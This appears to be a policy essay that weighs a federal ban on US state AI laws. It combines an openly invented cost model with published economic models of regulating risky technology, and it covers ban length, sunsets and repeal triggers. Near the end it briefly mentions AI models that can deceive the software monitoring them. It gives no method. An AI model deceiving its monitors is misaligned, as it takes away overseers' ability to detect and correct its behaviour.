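Collingridge advised governments to keep several options open, to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can correct, and to manage entrenchment before it becomes a problem. A legislature can follow that advice by waiting, since a state that passes no chatbot law this year can pass one next year if children start coming to harm. A ban on state regulation removes that option, whatever the state learns in the meantime.

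Legislatures can already avoid premature rules by waiting, so a ban needs another justification. The best one is certainty for investors, who may hold back if any of fifty legislatures could change the rules at its next session. AEI's article says the moratorium "trades legislative flexibility for market certainty" and concedes that the loss of options is the strongest argument against it.

Some evidence suggests that the prospect of legal change deters innovation. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding that patenting of implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law. But most of the recent AI proposals would leave liability law alone, so they would not remove uncertainty about liability.

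### When a ban costs more than it saves

A small model, invented for illustration, shows how the length of a ban matters. Suppose that a ban lasts *T* years and saves the country *b* a year by preventing bad state rules. A serious harm that good state rules would have stopped appears at a rate of λ a year. Once it appears, it costs *h* a year until the ban ends. The expected number of years of harm is

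T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ

so the ban loses when

h(T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ) > bT

Let *b* be $1 billion, *h* be $10 billion and λ be 0.1, so the harm takes ten years to appear on average.

| Length of ban | Cost of bad rules avoided | Expected cost of harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| 2 years | $2 billion | $1.9 billion | +$0.1 billion |
| 3 years | $3 billion | $4.1 billion | −$1.1 billion |
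| 5 years | $5 billion | $10.7 billion | −$5.7 billion |
| 10 years | $10 billion | $36.8 billion | −$26.8 billion |

The ban's net benefit is greatest at a length of about one year and falls to zero at about 2.1 years. Doubling the length of a short ban doubles the savings but roughly quadruples the harm, because the harm is more likely to appear and then has longer to continue. For short bans, the break-even length is approximately 2b/(λh), which gives two years here.

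Different assumptions give very different answers. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Ten-year ban: bad rules avoided | Ten-year ban: harm | Longest ban that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $10 billion | $36.8 billion | 2.1 years |
| Bad rules cost $5 billion a year | $50 billion | $36.8 billion | 15.9 years |
| State rules would stop only half the harm | $10 billion | $18.4 billion | 4.6 years |
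| States need two years to respond, and can prepare during the ban | $10 billion | $24.9 billion | 5.5 years |
| Congress lifts the ban a year after the harm appears | $6.9 billion | $6.1 billion | No limit |

Anyone who thinks state rules are very costly, or nearly useless, can therefore reasonably favour a long ban. The slowness of states is a weaker argument for one than it looks, because it reduces the harm a ban causes only if legislatures can prepare during the ban. They could have done so under the House's 2025 text, which barred enforcement but not new laws. In that case, if states need two years to respond to a harm, the country would suffer those two years of harm with or without the ban, and the ban causes only the harm that comes after. If a ban also forbids states to pass laws, they start work when it ends, the two-year delay is added to the length of the ban, and the harm caused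 by the ban goes back to $36.8 billion.

Early repeal makes the biggest difference. On these figures, a ten-year ban comes out ahead if Congress lifts it within about 14 months of the harm first appearing, including the time it takes anyone to notice. Congress can move that fast, as it did when it overrode Vermont's food labels within a month after they took effect. But food companies wanted the override, whereas the companies protected by a ban would oppose its repeal. The Senate's talks on AI safety in the autumn of 2026 are not encouraging either. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

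The model also leaves out the worst case, a single irreversible disaster, because it covers only continuing harms that rules can stop. Rules can help with such a disaster only if they exist beforehand, so lifting the ban afterwards would not help the victims.

### Published models of when to regulate

Economists have studied the related question of how fast a society should adopt a powerful technology that might turn out to be dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch to such a technology. In the paper's main example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the industries using the technology could not then switch back, and the yearly damage in each would be one to five times what it produced. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated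 chance that one will ever happen, and by the paper's formula it falls from 20 percent to about 13 percent after ten such years.

The best policy in this example is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology also does more damage, and a short delay matters little when the eventual gains are so large. Firms bear only part of the damage, so without regulation they adopt too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on each industry's use could correct this. A "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk industries proceed and holds back the others until the technology looks safer, could partly correct it.

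With the model's figures, the right tax is highest at the start and falls as years pass without incident. A ban on regulation during the first decade would therefore remove the government's power to act when, under the model, restraint should be greatest.

Their risk is lower than the 10 percent a year in the invented example. In the break-even calculation, their figures give only about 0.43 expected years of harm during a ten-year ban. If bad rules cost $1 billion a year, the ban costs more than it saves only if the harm exceeds about $23 billion a year. The disasters they have in mind would cost far more, but someone who expects only modest harms could accept their probabilities and still support the ban.

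Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge comes with time, however few people use the technology, but Gans assumes that harms show up only through use, which favours moving faster. For example, suppose that full use of a technology is worth 1 in each of two periods, that the damage if it is harmful is 5 per period, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. With nothing to learn, full use is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 20 percent. But if regulators can withdraw the technology once they see the harm, trying it out is worthwhile up to about 32 percent, because the value of what they learn can outweigh an expected loss in the first period. If nobody can reverse adoption, immediate full use makes sense only below about 12 percent.

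A ban on regulation takes away the power to withdraw the technology. Regulators may see the harm in the first period, but use continues in the second, and the threshold drops from 32 percent back to 20. The economic case for rapid adoption therefore depends on the power that a ban suspends. Companies might withdraw a harmful product themselves, especially if it hurt their own customers, but they have less reason to when it harms other people.

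A third model includes both ways of learning. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how a regulator should treat a company that may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They recommend that the regulator cap how far the company can scale up the technology by each date, and decide how fast to raise the cap as evidence comes in. The company may choose to go more slowly. They prove that this policy gives the best result in the worst case, and that it is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would always want to keep following.

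A fixed-term ban on regulation would probably fail that last test, because a legislature that saw serious harm in the second year would wish it had kept its power to regulate. Supporters see this constraint as the point of a ban, since investors can't rely on a promise that the government can drop at any time. But companies would then benefit most from the ban in the years when the public most needs the government to repeal it.

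### Bargaining after a ban

The invented calculation treats what officials know as fixed. In practice, a ban also cuts off much of the evidence that would help Congress decide what to do next. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* credits state AI laws, whatever their faults, with raising public awareness, influencing business practice and giving policymakers early models. Without state laws such as SB 53 to copy, Congress would have to write its rules from theory.

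Congress would also have less reason to write rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the history as showing that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal one. Suppose a company expects state laws to cost it $3 million a year and a federal law to cost $2 million. If the federal law would replace the state ones, the company saves $1 million a year by supporting it. If Congress has already banned the state laws, the same federal law adds $2 million a year to the company's costs. Bullock makes this argument against bans that come with a promise of federal rules later.

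AEI's article, by contrast, predicts that a ban would put more pressure on Congress, because lawmakers could no longer point to the states as proof that somebody is dealing with AI. Privacy law lends this some support, since state laws can gain defenders who then block a national one. Nineteen states had passed general privacy laws by June 2025, but Congress had passed none, and the article blames this largely on Senator Maria Cantwell's opposition to any federal law that would override California's.

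Both sides may be right about the people they have in mind. A ban would make advocates of regulation more eager for a federal law and companies less eager. Since a Senate bill usually needs votes from both camps, the most likely results are no law or one on the companies' terms. The events of 2025 and 2026 fit Bullock's account better, since supporters of preemption began to offer federal duties only after the Senate had rejected the moratorium. But the stalled talks also show that state laws can prompt Congress to negotiate without producing an agreement.

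Companies that benefit from a ban would have the money and motive to defend it. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) describes AI companies and investors spending growing sums on lobbying to promote the argument about a patchwork of state laws. The people a ban would harm are harder to organise because many of them do not yet know it would harm them. This helps explain why Congress has so often renewed temporary bans.

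A ban could also weaken voluntary commitments, such as those in the White House accord. David Beier, a former adviser to Vice President Al Gore, argues in The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* that voluntary standards work only when companies face a credible threat of regulation. He considers laws like SB 53 temporary and would accept a similar federal law in their place.

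### Early rules that harden and late rules that overreach

The best reason to act before states do is that bad early rules may last. Companies build products and compliance departments around them, other states copy them, and companies that have paid to comply may not want their rivals to avoid the same expense. According to AEI's article, a senior technology executive said that, under the many state privacy laws, the company would be legally defensible but perhaps never "technically compliant".

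Suppose, in the invented model, that bad early rules would stay in force for ten years after the ban would have ended, and that states would write better ones if they waited. The ban then saves an extra $10 billion, and its break-even length rises from 2.1 years to 6.3. The most beneficial length is still about one year, because any ban long enough to prevent the bad rules saves the full extra $10 billion. The argument therefore supports a pause only for as long as states need to learn to write better rules, and they would learn more slowly if none of them could try any.

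It is uncertain how often early AI rules would become hard to change. Colorado replaced its act before it took effect, and AEI's article itself reports that the European Union was considering delaying parts of its AI Act. Bans also become hard to change, as the renewals of the spaceflight ban show. A state that regrets its own law can repeal it without persuading Congress.

Bullock warns the industry that if states can do nothing while AI improves and real dangers emerge, a disaster may produce "considerable political pressure for heavy-handed regulation", which would cost companies far more than state laws would have. Fu and Phillips-Robins give several cases in which accidents prompted federal action. In 1958, after fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft, Congress created what became the Federal Aviation Administration. Safety concerns, heightened by reactor accidents in Idaho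 in 1961 and Michigan in 1966, led it to set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The derivatives rules of 2010 also followed a financial crisis.

These cases show that disasters lead to federal laws, but not that the laws were harsher than necessary, or that earlier state rules would have made them milder. A ban could still plausibly lead to harsher laws after a disaster, because legislators who act in a hurry, with no tested rules to borrow, are more likely to choose crude ones. A company that wants predictable regulation should count this risk as a disadvantage of a ban.

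### Making a ban easier to end

Bullock's main remedy is to make preemption no wider than the federal policy that comes with it. A federal law that protected whistleblowers and required transparency from frontier developers would override state laws only on those two subjects, leaving in place, for example, state rules on self-driving cars. States could still respond to dangers that Congress had not thought of. Bullock sees some promise in a proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball, which would pair a federal transparency law with a three-year override of state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. He praises Ball for naming the categories but thinks the mental health category is much too broad.

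Even a narrow ban can cause problems in the area it covers. If the federal rule on reporting cyberattacks becomes outdated, for example, states cannot fill the gap, so the agency in charge needs the power to update it.

Required reporting during a ban, as in the June 2026 draft, would replace some of the lost information. The companies best placed to foresee a danger may not volunteer what they know. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, points out that companies often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology, which gives them little incentive to be truthful. Reports would help officials notice harm sooner, but they would not show whether a particular rule works, because no state could try one. Congress could preserve some of that evidence by letting a few states keep regulating, as it let California do for vehicle emissions.

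Proposed lengths for a ban on state AI laws vary widely. According to AEI's article, five years "might be the sweet spot" because Congress needs time to study the technology. Bullock doubts that three years is short enough and suggests two. Writing in November 2025, he notes that OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years earlier.

Suppose Congress had banned state AI laws on the day ChatGPT appeared, November 30, 2022. A two-year ban would have ended before any state passed a frontier law. A three-year ban would have ended two months after SB 53 was enacted, before the law took effect, and about four months before Anthropic announced Mythos. A five-year ban would last until late 2027, and a ten-year ban until late 2032. Exceptions written in 2022 might have covered deepfakes and hiring software, but probably not models that can carry out cyberattacks or deceive the software that monitors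 them.

If Congress wants to ban state rules on the development of advanced AI, two years is a sensible upper limit. A Congress lasts two years, so each new one would have to decide whether to continue the ban. Two years is also close to the break-even length in the model, though that result depends on made-up figures. If faster progress doubled the rate at which serious harms appear, the break-even length would fall to about one year.

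A short sunset also has a weakness, because a period without visible harm is weak evidence of safety. If a harm occurs on average once every ten years, there is an 82 percent chance that it will not occur in a given two-year period. Someone who at first thought this risk and no risk equally likely would, after two years without harm, still put the chance that the risk was real at 45 percent. Supporters would cite those two years as a reason to renew the ban, and after four renewals a two-year ban would have lasted ten years. The evidence would be even weaker if nobody was required to report problems.

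An automatic trigger ends a ban when a stated event occurs, so Congress does not have to notice the harm and vote. In the invented model, a ten-year ban with a trigger that ended it three months after the harm appeared would avoid $6.5 billion in costs from bad rules and allow $1.6 billion in harm. The net gain of $4.9 billion is almost ten times that of the best ban with a fixed end date.

But triggers are hard to write. If the event is a death caused by an AI system, lawyers could spend years arguing over the cause while the ban stayed in place. A company that wanted to keep the ban would have a reason not to report the event. And if the first event is a catastrophe, the trigger comes too late. It would help to include near misses, as Congress did in the spaceflight act. Congress could also end the ban when models reach a stated level of capability, which is closer to the adjustable cap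 that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. Officials would then need tests that companies could not easily game, and a very sensitive trigger would leave investors with little certainty.

A trigger tied to a missed deadline is simpler, because a judge can check a date without deciding what caused an accident. Congress could write a ban on state rules to end if the federal rules meant to replace them are not in force by a certain date. Such a deadline might have shortened the five-year gap after Congress overrode Vermont's food labels. Companies that wanted the ban to continue would also have a reason to help finish the federal rules.
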